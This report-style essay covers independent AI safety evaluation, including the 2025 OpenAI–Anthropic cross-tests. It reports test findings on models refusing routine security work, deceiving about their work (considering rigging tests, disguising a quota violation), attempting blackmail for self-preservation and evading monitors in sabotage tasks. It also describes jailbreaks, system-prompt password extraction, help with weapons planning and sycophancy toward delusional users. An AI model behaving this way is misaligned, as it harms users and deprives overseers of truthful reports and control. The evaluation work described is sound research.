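Outside evaluators depend on the developer's employees as well as on contracts, because employees know which records exist and which questions to ask. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* gives the date as October 1, 2026. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation.

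The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* gives the fullest account. On September 1, a news site published claims about a technique in Astra that made the model more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI looked for the source of the leak. Its security team asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had used disappearing messages on Signal to talk to Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research. METR had contracted Greenblatt to help analyse the Hugging Face logs.

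OpenAI says its investigation found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a public statement, which The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces, the company says the breach of trust went beyond what the researchers described and denies ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns. OpenAI told the Journal that it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. It has not said publicly what information it believes the researchers mishandled.

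All three deny sharing confidential information outside the company, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to reporters. Korbak says he was told, only verbally, that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* reports his reply that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had shared a proposal with Greenblatt about keeping models' reasoning visible, and says he first removed company secrets and had permission to discuss it. Wang says OpenAI cited repeated access to an executive's email. According to Wang, the company had ignored a request to remove that access nearly a year earlier, and Wang opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the access itself was not the problem.

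The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. OpenAI may have found a serious breach that it can't describe without making it worse, or it may have treated ordinary contact with an investigator as disloyalty. The three had been arguing inside the company for more openness with outsiders, so a colleague could reasonably suspect a connection even if there was none.

That suspicion can hinder evaluators whether or not it is true. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) quotes a post in which Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. This is second-hand testimony from someone in a dispute with OpenAI, but the fear is plausible, because employees who don't know which conversation led to Korbak losing his job can't be sure of avoiding a similar one.

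Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to pull back from METR. OpenAI did not openly do so, and METR was among the four evaluators it signed agreements with in November. Korbak suggested that companies write clear rules on how staff may talk to auditors, which would also protect trade secrets because employees would know the limits.

California's SB 53 offers limited help. As enacted in 2025, it forbids large developers to retaliate against certain safety staff who report a serious danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to act. The law does not include outside evaluators such as METR among those recipients.

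### What the AEF-1 standard asks for

Evaluators have tried to strengthen their position by agreeing on minimum conditions. AEF-1, a voluntary standard, recommends 20 business days for many assessments and covers conflicts of interest, control of the analysis, disclosure of methods and the handling of secrets. SecureBio has published how it applies each part.

SecureBio chooses its own methods and controls the analysis and the wording of its public reports. No developer may have organisational or financial control over its work. Developers see a report in advance and can point out confidential business information, but they may not use redactions to hide poor performance or unfavourable findings. If SecureBio removes something, it tells readers whether the removal materially affects its conclusions.

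SecureBio also goes beyond AEF-1 by publishing its own report or statement alongside the company's where disclosure is appropriate. Without SecureBio's own account, a developer could quote only the reassuring part of a result in its system card.

An evaluator in Anthropic's first tier would find it hard to follow these principles. Even if the evaluator forbids selective redaction, the company can block the whole report when publication requires its approval. SecureBio could disclose that condition or turn down the work, but each evaluator that refuses leaves room for one with lower standards. AEF-1 would be much stronger if developers also agreed not to bypass it. OpenAI moved partly in this direction in September, when it said that companies and assessors should agree on scope and access in advance and disclose methods and conflicts, and that assessors should control their findings, subject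 to protection for sensitive information.

### The White House accord

The accord that six companies signed on September 29, 2026 asks for more than outside testing. Infosecurity Magazine describes four layers of control. The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI company, which now belongs to SpaceX. In December they agreed on dates, which the White House published and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, sets out:

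| Layer | What the company should have | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment, and prevent unintended hacking | Roadmap by December 31, 2026; minimum standards in place by January 31, 2027 |
| 2 | An internal team that checks whether the controls work and problems get fixed | December 31, 2026 |
| 3 | An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls | Hired by December 31, 2026; no date for finishing the work |
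| 4 | An independent board committee that oversees the other layers and receives their reports | Aim to meet by January 31, 2027 |

The outside auditor reports to board members as well as to the people whose work it examines, so a manager can't simply keep an awkward finding from the board. But the board still answers to the company, and the accord does not require anyone to publish the auditor's report.

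The accord also creates no legal duties. President Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with a friendly firm for a narrow review, and would not break the accord even if the review took years.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, makes the related criticism that the accord does not specify who is qualified to do assessments, what independence requires or how to deal with conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties before work begins, and independent checks on assessors, with extra scrutiny for any firm that assesses controls it helped a company design.

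Desai has a financial interest in the answer. Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, so it would gain from rules that made accreditation important, and Fortune disclosed this alongside the article. But the gaps are plain from the accord, and evaluators object to some of the same conflicts in their open letter. Desai's financial interest matters more in judging the proposed remedy. Accreditation suits firms that check whether a company follows its procedures, but it might exclude a small research group that is better at finding out what a model can do. Desai accepts that both kinds of expertise are necessary and that neither qualifies someone to assess everything.

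### Law and the American testing centre

State law has so far done little to settle who oversees outside evaluators. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made developers of the largest models hire an outside auditor every year, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. SB 53, which replaced it a year later, requires large developers to explain how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and to report how far outside evaluators were involved in testing a new model. As enacted, it did not require developers to use outside evaluators, so a company that used none could comply by reporting that.

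Fathom, a non-profit, has promoted legislation for private "independent verification organizations" that would check AI companies' work. A state licence could give these organizations authority that does not depend on the developer's goodwill. Licensing would not be enough, however, if developers could still choose the most lenient licensed organization.

Government testing would remove the commercial conflict of interest but create a political one. AP's *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that officials at CAISSI, an independent division of the Commerce Department, had recently been asked to report informally to an office of the White House. The administration has made the growth of the AI industry a priority and has praised the companies for policing themselves. Staff who report to it might feel pressure to play down an alarming result about a favoured company,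 or to be harsher on one that had fallen out with the president.

An informal reporting line doesn't prove that anyone has changed a finding, but outsiders would struggle to tell if anyone had, because the centre had also stopped publishing its research. Developers may share less with government testers if they expect sensitive results to reach political staff.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how much payment and selection affect auditors comes from pollution control in India. Factories in Gujarat with a high potential to pollute had to submit yearly environmental audits, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year test of an alternative, conducted with the state regulator.

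The researchers randomly divided 473 factories into two groups of roughly equal size. One group continued to hire auditors in the usual way. For the other, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers also repeated about 20% of the pollution readings, chosen at random. In the second year, auditors in this group could earn more for accurate reports.

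The usual system was largely corrupt. Under it, auditors reported that only 7% of factories broke the limit for particulate matter, when the true figure was 59%. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied. In response, the factories cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts.

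The improvement remained when the researchers compared the same auditors' work under the two systems. This suggests that incentives caused it, rather than differences in the auditors' honesty. But the experiment changed selection, payment and rechecking together, so it can't show how much each contributed.

The rechecks may have mattered because even a modest number can deter repeated cheating, provided that a bad result has consequences. If an auditor falsifies ten readings and inspectors independently recheck each with a probability of 20%, the chance that they recheck at least one is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%.

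Much of this design could work for AI. Developers could pay into a common fund, and an independent body could choose an evaluator for each model from a list of qualified ones. A second team could repeat a random sample of tests. Koivula and Tlaie cite an older precedent, the German inspection bodies known as TÜV. After a brewery's steam boiler exploded in 1865, more than 20 business owners founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. An inspector that also insures the boiler has more reason to find faults, because it pays if the boiler explodes.

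The size of the effect probably won't carry over to AI evaluation. Gujarat's auditors were inventing numbers, and nobody has shown that AI evaluators do the same. Their reports are more likely to have a narrow scope, a missing comparison or softened wording, none of which a second measurement would catch. AI evaluations are also harder to recheck. Chimney emissions have a legal limit and an agreed method of measurement, whereas two honest AI evaluators can get different results because they used different prompts or budgets. If inspectors punished every disagreement, evaluators would learn to copy one another.

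Random assignment would also require more qualified evaluators. One competent engineer can replace another at a factory, but few organisations can test a model for biological risks, and even fewer can test for sabotage by AI agents. For some risks, there might be only two qualified evaluators.

The Gujarat factories had no choice about being audited, and paying the auditors from a central fund removed their reason to please the factories. The biggest difference is that METR already takes no money from the AI companies but depends on them for access. Paying METR from a common fund would not remove that dependence. An equivalent reform for AI would have to prevent developers from shutting out evaluators whose last report they disliked.

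## How OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

A rival developer has its own money, staff and tests, so the company whose model it examines can't influence it through fees, although that company can still refuse access. In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on models the other had already released, and they published separate reports on August 27. Newer models have since replaced all of those involved, so the findings are out of date, but the reports still describe in unusual detail how two competitors tested each other's models.

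### Models, access and safeguards

OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which answered directly, and o3 and o4-mini, which wrote out private reasoning first (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*). Each company also ran its tests on its own models for comparison. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research helped arrange the exercise.

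Both teams used the public API, which lets outside software send requests to a model. They therefore tested the models directly, without the instructions and filters that ChatGPT and the Claude app can add. Each company also relaxed some of the filters around its own models to keep those filters from interrupting the other's tests.

The two teams had unequal access. OpenAI read Claude's written reasoning and quoted it in its report, but Anthropic could not use any test that depends on a model's private reasoning. Anthropic also left out o3-pro, OpenAI's flagship reasoning model, because that model didn't work with the version of the API that Anthropic's tools supported best.

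Each company chose what to measure. Anthropic focused on sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery), help with misuse, whistleblowing, self-preservation and the ability to evade oversight. OpenAI tested whether models follow the right instructions, resist jailbreaks, avoid making up facts and refrain from scheming, for example by lying about their work. Both wanted to know what a model might try in a difficult situation, but neither estimated how often such situations arise. The companies exchanged results before publication to reduce the risk of serious misunderstandings.

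### What Anthropic found

Anthropic's main tool worked much like Petri and produced more than a thousand long conversations from 250 short prompts. A helpful-only version of Claude Opus 4 was the auditor, and Opus 4 judged the transcripts, usually without being told which model had produced them. Anthropic warned that the scores depended on a fairly arbitrary set of prompts, so only clear differences between models meant much.

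Some of the clearest differences between the models were in how they handled misuse. Anthropic encouraged the models to comply through a system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 then helped simulated users shop for nuclear materials on the dark web, make methamphetamine and bombs, and plan terrorist attacks. In most cases, a direct request was enough. In a milder example, GPT-4.1 recommended leveraged funds and cryptocurrency to a 68-year-old widow because this would raise the adviser's yearly fees from about 1% to 3%.

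Anthropic's Opus 4 did many of the same things, although it resisted more and often needed an elaborate pretext. Sonnet 4 and o3 were the most cautious, but o3 refused inappropriately in about 4% of these extreme scenarios, compared with less than 1% for Sonnet 4. In one scenario, o3 refused routine security work, even reviewing a document.

Anthropic also had an auditor look for bad behaviour without a list of scenarios, 50 times per model. With this method, o3 did no better than the Claude models, so its good result on misuse depended partly on how Anthropic searched.

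Anthropic concluded that every model except o3 struggled with sycophancy to some degree. In the worst cases, models encouraged users who seemed to have delusions. This was especially common with Opus 4 and GPT-4.1, which typically suggested at first that the user get help, then began encouraging the delusions after a few turns. Even o3 did this at least once, with a simulated cancer patient who claimed that an oncologist was poisoning them and later said the plot also involved multiple murders and organised crime. o3 gave detailed advice on documenting the evidence and never expressed suitable doubt.

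All the models occasionally reported apparent wrongdoing to outsiders without being told to, and Opus 4 did so slightly more often than the others. In one test, GPT-4.1 ran the water supply of a fictional city during a drought and emailed reporters when executives tried to give luxury districts priority for water again.

The tests of self-preservation worked less well. The auditor often failed to set up the complicated scenarios properly and the judge lost track of the effects of the model's actions, so Anthropic published no scores from these tests. It relied instead on scenarios its researchers had built by hand, including one in which a model can attempt blackmail. In a version modified for reasoning models, o3 attempted blackmail in 9% of samples and o4-mini in 1%. GPT-4.1 behaved badly about as often as Anthropic's Sonnet models. Anthropic took these results as proof that every model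 would do such things under some prompts, but not as a measure of how misaligned each one was.

Newer models score much better on scenarios of this kind. *From 8B to frontier*, a later study of 22 models, found rates of 0–1% for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and three other models from the two companies. Some of the improvement may come from familiarity with the tests, since Anthropic had published its test materials.

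Anthropic used SHADE-Arena to test how well models could evade oversight. In each test, a model has to complete an ordinary task and a harmful one without a monitoring model detecting the harmful one. The Claude models succeeded at subtle sabotage significantly more often than OpenAI's did. Anthropic attributed most of the gap to differences in the models' general ability to work in its test setup. That setup discarded the models' hidden reasoning between turns, which may have hurt the performance of o3 and o4-mini most. No model succeeded often enough to cause Anthropic acute concern.

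### What OpenAI found

OpenAI first tested the instruction hierarchy, the rule that a system prompt outranks a user's requests. It hid a password in the system prompt and tried to get the model to reveal it. Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all scored perfectly on one set of attacks, and on a harder set the Claude models matched or slightly beat OpenAI's reasoning models. The Claude models also did slightly better than o3 when users tried over several turns to persuade a model to ignore its instructions. But Claude sometimes failed. In one case, Opus 4 recognised the trick in its reasoning, then revealed the password while explaining that the user's message did not match it.

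To test resistance to jailbreaks, OpenAI gave each model 60 forbidden questions in about 20 variations each, roughly 1,200 attempts in all, and compared how the models handled the most harmful tenth. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini scored slightly higher than the Claude models, which were most vulnerable to questions about the past. For example, both Claude models answered a question about which tactics for promoting racism had once been most effective. But OpenAI's staff read many of the responses and concluded that errors by the automated grader explained most of the gap. Even allowing for those errors, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did clearly worse than the other four models.

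In another test, OpenAI told models to act as a maths tutor and not give away answers. Far-fetched stories, such as a "Tutor of the Month" prize, did not fool any model. The most effective prompt was a calm request from someone claiming to be a fellow tutor who wanted to evaluate the model's teaching. Sonnet 4 with its reasoning switched off did much better than Opus 4 with reasoning, so more reasoning did not always make a model more resistant.

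The two companies' models differed most in hallucination, the tendency to make up facts. OpenAI asked factual questions without letting the models search the web, and the Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of them. Both Claude models refused about a third of history questions, but on music and entertainment, Opus 4 refused 62% and Sonnet 4 refused 81%. When Sonnet 4 did answer questions on music and entertainment, it was right only a quarter of the time.

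OpenAI's models nearly always tried to answer, so they gave more correct answers and many more false ones. The ratio of right to wrong answers was about the same for o3 and the two Claude models. An invented example shows why this makes them hard to rank:

| Out of 100 questions | Refused | Right | Wrong | Right when it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious model | 70 | 12 | 18 | 40% |
| Willing model | 5 | 38 | 57 | 40% |

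Someone who mainly fears false statements would prefer the cautious model, though the other might suit a person who can check the answers. OpenAI interpreted Claude's refusals as a sign that the models were aware of their uncertainty. That is probably true to some extent, but a model that refused mainly the questions it would get wrong should be right more often on the rest. The similar ratios suggest that Claude either chose its refusals imperfectly or knew fewer of the answers. OpenAI also noted that all the models did extremely well on such questions when they could browse, so the test is artificial.

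OpenAI tested for scheming by running 13 scenarios, which it had designed with Apollo Research, 100 times each. In one, an agent can get a powerful tool only by promising a supervisor not to use it, and later finds that breaking the promise would lead to a much better outcome. On average, o3 and Sonnet 4 schemed least. Opus 4 schemed more with reasoning than without, and o4-mini did about as badly. Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?* puts every model's average below 25%.

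An average over 13 scenarios can hide differences between models. A model that always schemes in one scenario and never in the other 12 averages 7.7%, the same as a model that schemes 7.7% of the time in every scenario. OpenAI therefore also counted the scenarios in which each model schemed rarely or never. It found almost no difference between the two companies' models overall.

OpenAI's researchers found a difference in how the models reasoned. When o3 planned to lie, it usually wrote so plainly in its reasoning. For example, it recognised that it could not sort a million numbers as fast as a task required, considered rigging the tests, and then claimed to have finished. Opus 4 tended not to describe its plans as deceptive. After using a loophole to exceed its computing quota, it planned to present the change "as a potential misunderstanding rather than an intentional violation". A monitor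 that searched for open admissions would have caught o3 more easily than Opus 4, although the two models had similar intentions in these examples.

### How the tests favoured one side or the other

Both companies said they were not attempting a like-for-like comparison. They had mostly reused internal tests with few changes, and many of those tests suited one company's models better than the other's:

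| Test | Source of the problem | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Blackmail and similar scenarios | Anthropic built them around Claude's known problems | Made OpenAI's models look better |
| Conflicts between system prompt and user | Human red-teamers found the prompts by attacking particular models, and OpenAI replayed them on the others | Made Claude look better |
| Scheming | OpenAI developed almost all the scenarios against its own smaller reasoning models | Made Claude look better |
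| Jailbreaks | The grader marked some subtle refusals as failures, more often for Claude | Made OpenAI's models look better |
| Maths tutor | OpenAI left out developer messages, an extra layer of instructions that Claude lacked | Made OpenAI's models look worse |

Excluding developer messages had a large effect on one model. With them, GPT-4.1 scored above 0.75 on the tutor test and o3 scored above 0.98. OpenAI excluded them to make the comparison fairer, but this meant testing its own models without a protection that customers could use.

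Anthropic's harness caused a different problem because, in many tests, it required models to call tools by writing commands in the conversation text. Anthropic had optimised this format for Claude, while OpenAI's models normally use a separate mechanism. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors in about 6% of all transcripts, most often by saying they would use a tool and then ending their turn.

This handicap could also have made OpenAI's models look safer, because a model that tries to leak a document but gets the command wrong does no harm. Anthropic believed the errors had not substantially changed its findings on misuse or sycophancy, which depended less on tools, but had made the most complex scenarios hard to interpret. Anthropic also ran Claude without extended reasoning in the automated audits, while o3 and o4-mini were reasoning models.

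Claude also judged both companies' models, so it may have favoured Anthropic's. Hiding the models' names doesn't fully prevent this because a judge may recognise a familiar style. But any bias didn't stop o3 from beating Claude on several measures.

The results are therefore poor evidence for ranking the two companies, but better evidence that particular weaknesses existed, especially where a tester's own models did badly or people checked the transcripts. For example, GPT-4.1 gave detailed help with an attack plan, which is a problem regardless of what Claude would have done.

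Both companies tested only models that had already been released, so the exercise could reveal problems with models in use but could not affect the decision to release them. OpenAI released a newer model, GPT-5, on August 7, after the testing but before the results were published.

### What the companies learned

OpenAI reported that Anthropic's results mostly confirmed what it already knew. Its own tests had also found that reasoning models did best, and the weaknesses Anthropic identified generally matched problems OpenAI was already working on. OpenAI valued the less familiar scenarios, such as those on whistleblowing, because they tested its models outside its usual concerns. It also found that more standardized testing software would make another exercise easier.

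OpenAI said GPT-5 improved on sycophancy, hallucination and misuse. It credited the progress on misuse partly to a new training method called Safe Completions. GPT-5 came out about a month after the testing ended, so Anthropic's findings probably had little influence on it.

Anthropic said OpenAI's results gave it new evidence about its models' robustness and ability to follow instructions, and that testing OpenAI's models showed it how to improve its own tests. In later tests, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.1 had improved significantly on misuse and moderately on sycophancy. It had also changed system prompts to reduce sycophancy. But neither company named a specific fix it had made because of the other's findings, so the clearest benefit was to the tests.

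Anthropic expected joint exercises to remain a small part of its safety testing because they took a lot of organising and often required experience with models the testers didn't know well. It thought publishing test materials for anyone to use would work better on a large scale. Developers could then run unfamiliar tests on their own models with the right tools, though outsiders would have to trust them to report the results.

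### Anthropic cuts off OpenAI's access

On August 1, 2025, after testing had ended but before the reports were published, news came out that Anthropic had revoked OpenAI's API access to Claude. *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) reports that Anthropic had discovered that OpenAI engineers were using its coding tool, Claude Code, while they prepared GPT-5. Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using Claude to build a competing product, train competing models or reverse engineer the service.

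OpenAI replied that developers commonly test other companies' systems to measure progress and improve safety. The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach* reports that OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools and compared it with its own models on coding, creative writing and sensitive subjects such as self-harm. OpenAI said it respected Anthropic's decision to block it but found it disappointing, and pointed out that it had not cut off Anthropic's access to its own models.

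Both descriptions could fit the same work. If OpenAI asked Claude and an early GPT-5 how they would reply to someone considering self-harm, the answers would help it both judge Claude's safety and improve a competing product.

Accounts differ on what Anthropic promised about future safety tests. According to Crouse, Anthropic said OpenAI could still have access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. The Decoder reports only a general commitment to allow such access, and notes that Anthropic did not clarify whether OpenAI would qualify.

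In June, Anthropic had already cut most of Windsurf's access to Claude after reports that OpenAI planned to buy the company, which makes a coding tool. Neither news account connects the August decision to the joint exercise, and the two companies still published their results together 26 days after it. But the dispute left it unclear whether OpenAI could repeat its tests on a newer Claude model.

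### The agreement discussed in 2026

On September 21, 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* first reported that the companies had discussed a contract for testing each other's models. 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a summary by a Chinese financial news site, reports that the companies and their lawyers had discussed a legally binding agreement earlier in the year. Each company would get API access to the other's commercial models, but not its unreleased ones, to look for vulnerabilities and possible dangers. Each would also promise not to keep the other's data.

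Other outlets disagree about what happened next. Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other’s AI models* describes negotiations still under way. Rai (2026) likewise writes in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* that details might change as the talks continued. But Ehsan (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* that the companies reached the formal contracting stage and then abandoned the deal for unknown reasons.

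Ehsan's account is second-hand because it relies on a podcast's summary of the reporting, but it fits the original headline, which says the companies "neared" a deal, and the timing of the lawyers' discussions "earlier this year". The talks had probably stalled or ended by September, but the public evidence doesn't establish this. Nobody has reported why, though Ehsan suggests trade secrets and legal liability as possible obstacles, without evidence that either stopped the deal.

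The proposed terms would have given the companies no more access to each other's models than they had in the 2025 exercise. They would not have let either company find a flaw before customers could encounter it. Their main advantage would have been a clear right to test, which might have prevented another argument over terms of service.

The promise not to keep data would have made it harder for each company to train its own models on the other's outputs. The promise could also have required them to delete the transcripts others would need to check their results, depending on how the contract defined data.

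A week before the talks became public, Elon Musk proposed a more ambitious plan in which the leading American developers and three or four Chinese ones would run safety tests on each other's models before release, according to La Tercera's *Elon Musk propone que las grandes empresas de IA prueben los modelos*. He acknowledged that competitors had not agreed to this.

Developers can still test a rival's released models without a joint arrangement if they have access. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), researchers from Anthropic and other organisations ran simulations on models from six developers, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.3. This was not a reciprocal exchange in which the other developers tested Claude and published their findings alongside Anthropic's. OpenAI and Anthropic do not appear to have announced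 a signed agreement or a second joint exercise by early December 2026.

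## Whether review by competitors builds or erodes trust

Supporters and opponents of testing between rivals can both cite the 2025 exercise. OpenAI and Anthropic published unflattering results about their own models as well as each other's, but they were already arguing over OpenAI's access to Claude before the reports came out.

A developer that lets a competitor test its model has to trust the competitor to test honestly and keep what it learns secret. If the companies also hope to slow a dangerous race, each has to trust the other to slow down when it does. Tests of a released model can provide evidence of honesty and, over time, of secrecy. They provide very little evidence of restraint, because a company that can only send requests to a rival's model can't see whether the rival has postponed a training run.

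Trust between developers and public trust in the industry can move in opposite directions. Two companies that always go easy on each other may trust each other completely, but the public has less reason to believe either. Companies that expect no favours from each other may write reports that outsiders find more convincing.

### The case for letting rivals test

According to iAfrica, OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba argued after the 2025 exercise that competition should not stop companies from working together on safety, and Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini hoped that such tests would become regular. iAfrica reported this second-hand and wrongly claimed that the exercise did not study sycophancy, so its account is more reliable for their general views than for their exact words.

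In July 2026, Elon Musk made the more specific proposal that developers get a week or two with a rival's new model before its release, so that "competitors can keep each other honest" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*). The government would act only if a company failed to deal with a problem that a rival had flagged. Musk doubts that officials who don't build frontier models can judge whether one is ready for release.

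It is less clear that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, supports cross-testing. Ehsan quotes him calling it "the smartest safety idea in months", but takes the remark from other coverage. When Herrera interviewed him directly for *Microsoft AI chief* (2026), Suleyman asked developers to disclose their models' capabilities to "responsible third parties", who need not include competitors.

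The best argument for using rivals as testers is that they have different tests. Developers write many of their tests around failures they have seen in their own models, so a competitor's tests are likely to cover others. OpenAI valued Anthropic's whistleblowing scenarios for this reason. Rivals also have a motive to search hard, since the other company may lose customers over a flaw they find, whereas an evaluator that needs the developer's permission to test the next model has more reason to be lenient.

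Musk's argument about skill is weaker. UK AISI's testers don't train frontier models, yet by their 2025 report they had found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested. A developer's staff probably know more about how training produces a fault, but a week of ordinary access would give them little chance to use that knowledge. Musk also has a stake in the plan, which would give his company an early look at its competitors' models.

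### What a rival could do with the access

The motive that makes a rival search hard also gives it a reason to publish selectively. Suppose that two models behave equally well, and one developer compares them on 20 independent tests. Each test has a 2.5% chance of making the rival's model look significantly worse through luck alone. The chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.975^20 ≈ 40%

A developer that publishes only that test has reported a real result and still misled its readers.

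A competitor reviewing a model could also copy it. In distillation, a developer trains its own model to imitate another model's replies. Ehsan points out that anyone who can send a model questions can collect the replies needed for this. A safety review produces far fewer replies than a large copying effort would use, but even a small number can be valuable. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained an open model on 1,000 questions with reasoning written by a Google model. When given extra time to think, it beat OpenAI's o1-preview on some competition mathematics. A reviewer who can read a rival model's written reasoning, as OpenAI could with Claude in 2025, may therefore gain useful training data as well as a list of flaws.

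Legal liability could help or hurt review by competitors. Ehsan quotes Musk as saying that the liability "would be enormous" if a company released a model after a rival had warned against it. The prospect of a lawsuit might persuade the company to fix the flaw, but it might also lead the company's lawyers to refuse the review so that no warning is on file. A rival could also exaggerate a warning to delay a launch.

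Companies that review each other for years might instead become lenient. Ehsan warns that two dominant developers could certify each other's models, which would make it harder for smaller companies to compete and would not make anyone much safer.

### When honesty pays

A simple repeated game shows when a developer has reason to review a rival's model honestly. Suppose two developers review each other's models once a year. Each honest round is worth *b* to each developer, because it learns about flaws it would have missed. In any round, a developer can also misuse the review, for instance by training on the transcripts, for a one-time gain of *g*. The other developer then ends the arrangement for good.

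The company has to weigh *g* against everything it would get from later rounds. It values each round at a fraction *δ* (delta) of the one before, so the later rounds are worth

*δb* + *δ*²*b* + *δ*³*b* + … = *δb*/(1 − *δ*)

Being honest is worthwhile when this is at least *g*, or equivalently when *δ* is at least *g*/(*b* + *g*). With *b* = 2 and *g* = 5, *δ* must be at least 5/7, or about 0.71.

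*δ* depends on how patient the company is and how likely it thinks another round is. A company that discounts next year's benefits by 5% and sees an 80% chance of another round has a *δ* of 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76, so it stays honest. Suppose it comes to believe that one developer may soon gain a lead that nobody can close, after which reviews would stop mattering. If it then puts the chance of another round at 60%, *δ* falls to 0.57, the later rounds are worth only about 2.7, and the company gains more from misuse.

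If both companies knew which round would be the last, the arrangement would fail from the first round. Neither would have a reason to be honest in the last round, so neither could lose anything by cheating in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

All this assumes that a company always notices when its rival misuses a review. If it notices with probability *q*, the expected loss from misuse shrinks to *q* × *δb*/(1 − *δ*), and honesty becomes harder to sustain:

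| *δ* | Value of later rounds | Chance of detection needed for honesty to pay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.57 | 2.7 | Misuse pays even if detection is certain |
| 0.76 | 6.3 | 79% |
| 0.90 | 18 | 28% |

Distillation is hard to prove from the outside, so *q* may be low. Companies can also punish misuse that didn't happen, and the 2025 dispute over Claude shows how easily this could occur.

The calculation can also lead companies to soften their reports. If they would rather receive mild reports than learn about their own flaws, each has a reason to go easy on the other to avoid retaliation the next year. A long relationship may therefore make secrets safer but findings less reliable.

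### Peer review among nuclear operators

David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, quit and argued in The Atlantic that AI companies should run like nuclear plants (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). American nuclear operators have long reviewed each other. After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), whose inspection teams include staff from other operators.

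Joseph Rees studied the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) and its plant reviews in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title refers to nuclear operators' belief that another serious accident at any plant could ruin them all. INPO's teams spend days inside a plant, watch people work and grade the plant. INPO has shared the grades with the industry's chief executives but not with the public, so a bad grade embarrasses an executive in front of peers.

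Embarrassment did not always get a plant to improve. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO sent a scathing assessment to the plant's owner, whose top executives then left. Rees concludes that INPO's influence depended heavily on the backing of a regulator that could close a plant.

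Unplanned reactor shutdowns became much rarer in the decade after INPO's founding. INPO probably contributed, but the regulator tightened its own rules in the same years, and no group of plants stayed outside INPO for comparison. Both INPO and the regulator failed to prevent serious damage at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers discovered in 2002 that acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel.

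The comparison between nuclear power and AI is weakest on competition. In the 1980s, most American utilities had regional monopolies, so an operator lost little by teaching another how to run a plant safely. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, sell to the same customers. AI developers also face a much weaker threat from the government. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reports that President Trump dismissed existential fears about AI as "a hoax" in September 2026. Because INPO keeps its grades private, its record is evidence that peer review can build trust among operators, but much weaker evidence that it can build trust among the public.

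### Peer review among accounting firms

Accounting firms are a closer match to AI developers because they compete for clients. From the late 1970s, American firms that audited public companies had other accountants review their work, usually every three years. The firm under review generally chose and paid its reviewer.

Audit firms' reviews of their competitors contained real information, though critics thought the reports were worthless. Hilary and Lennox (2005), in *The Credibility of Self-Regulation*, found that audit firms gained clients after a clean report and lost them after a critical one, so clients seem to have believed the reports. Casterella, Jensen and Knechel (2009), in *Is Self-Regulated Peer Review Effective at Signaling Audit Quality?*, used an insurer's records to show that the reports also helped predict which firms would face malpractice claims.

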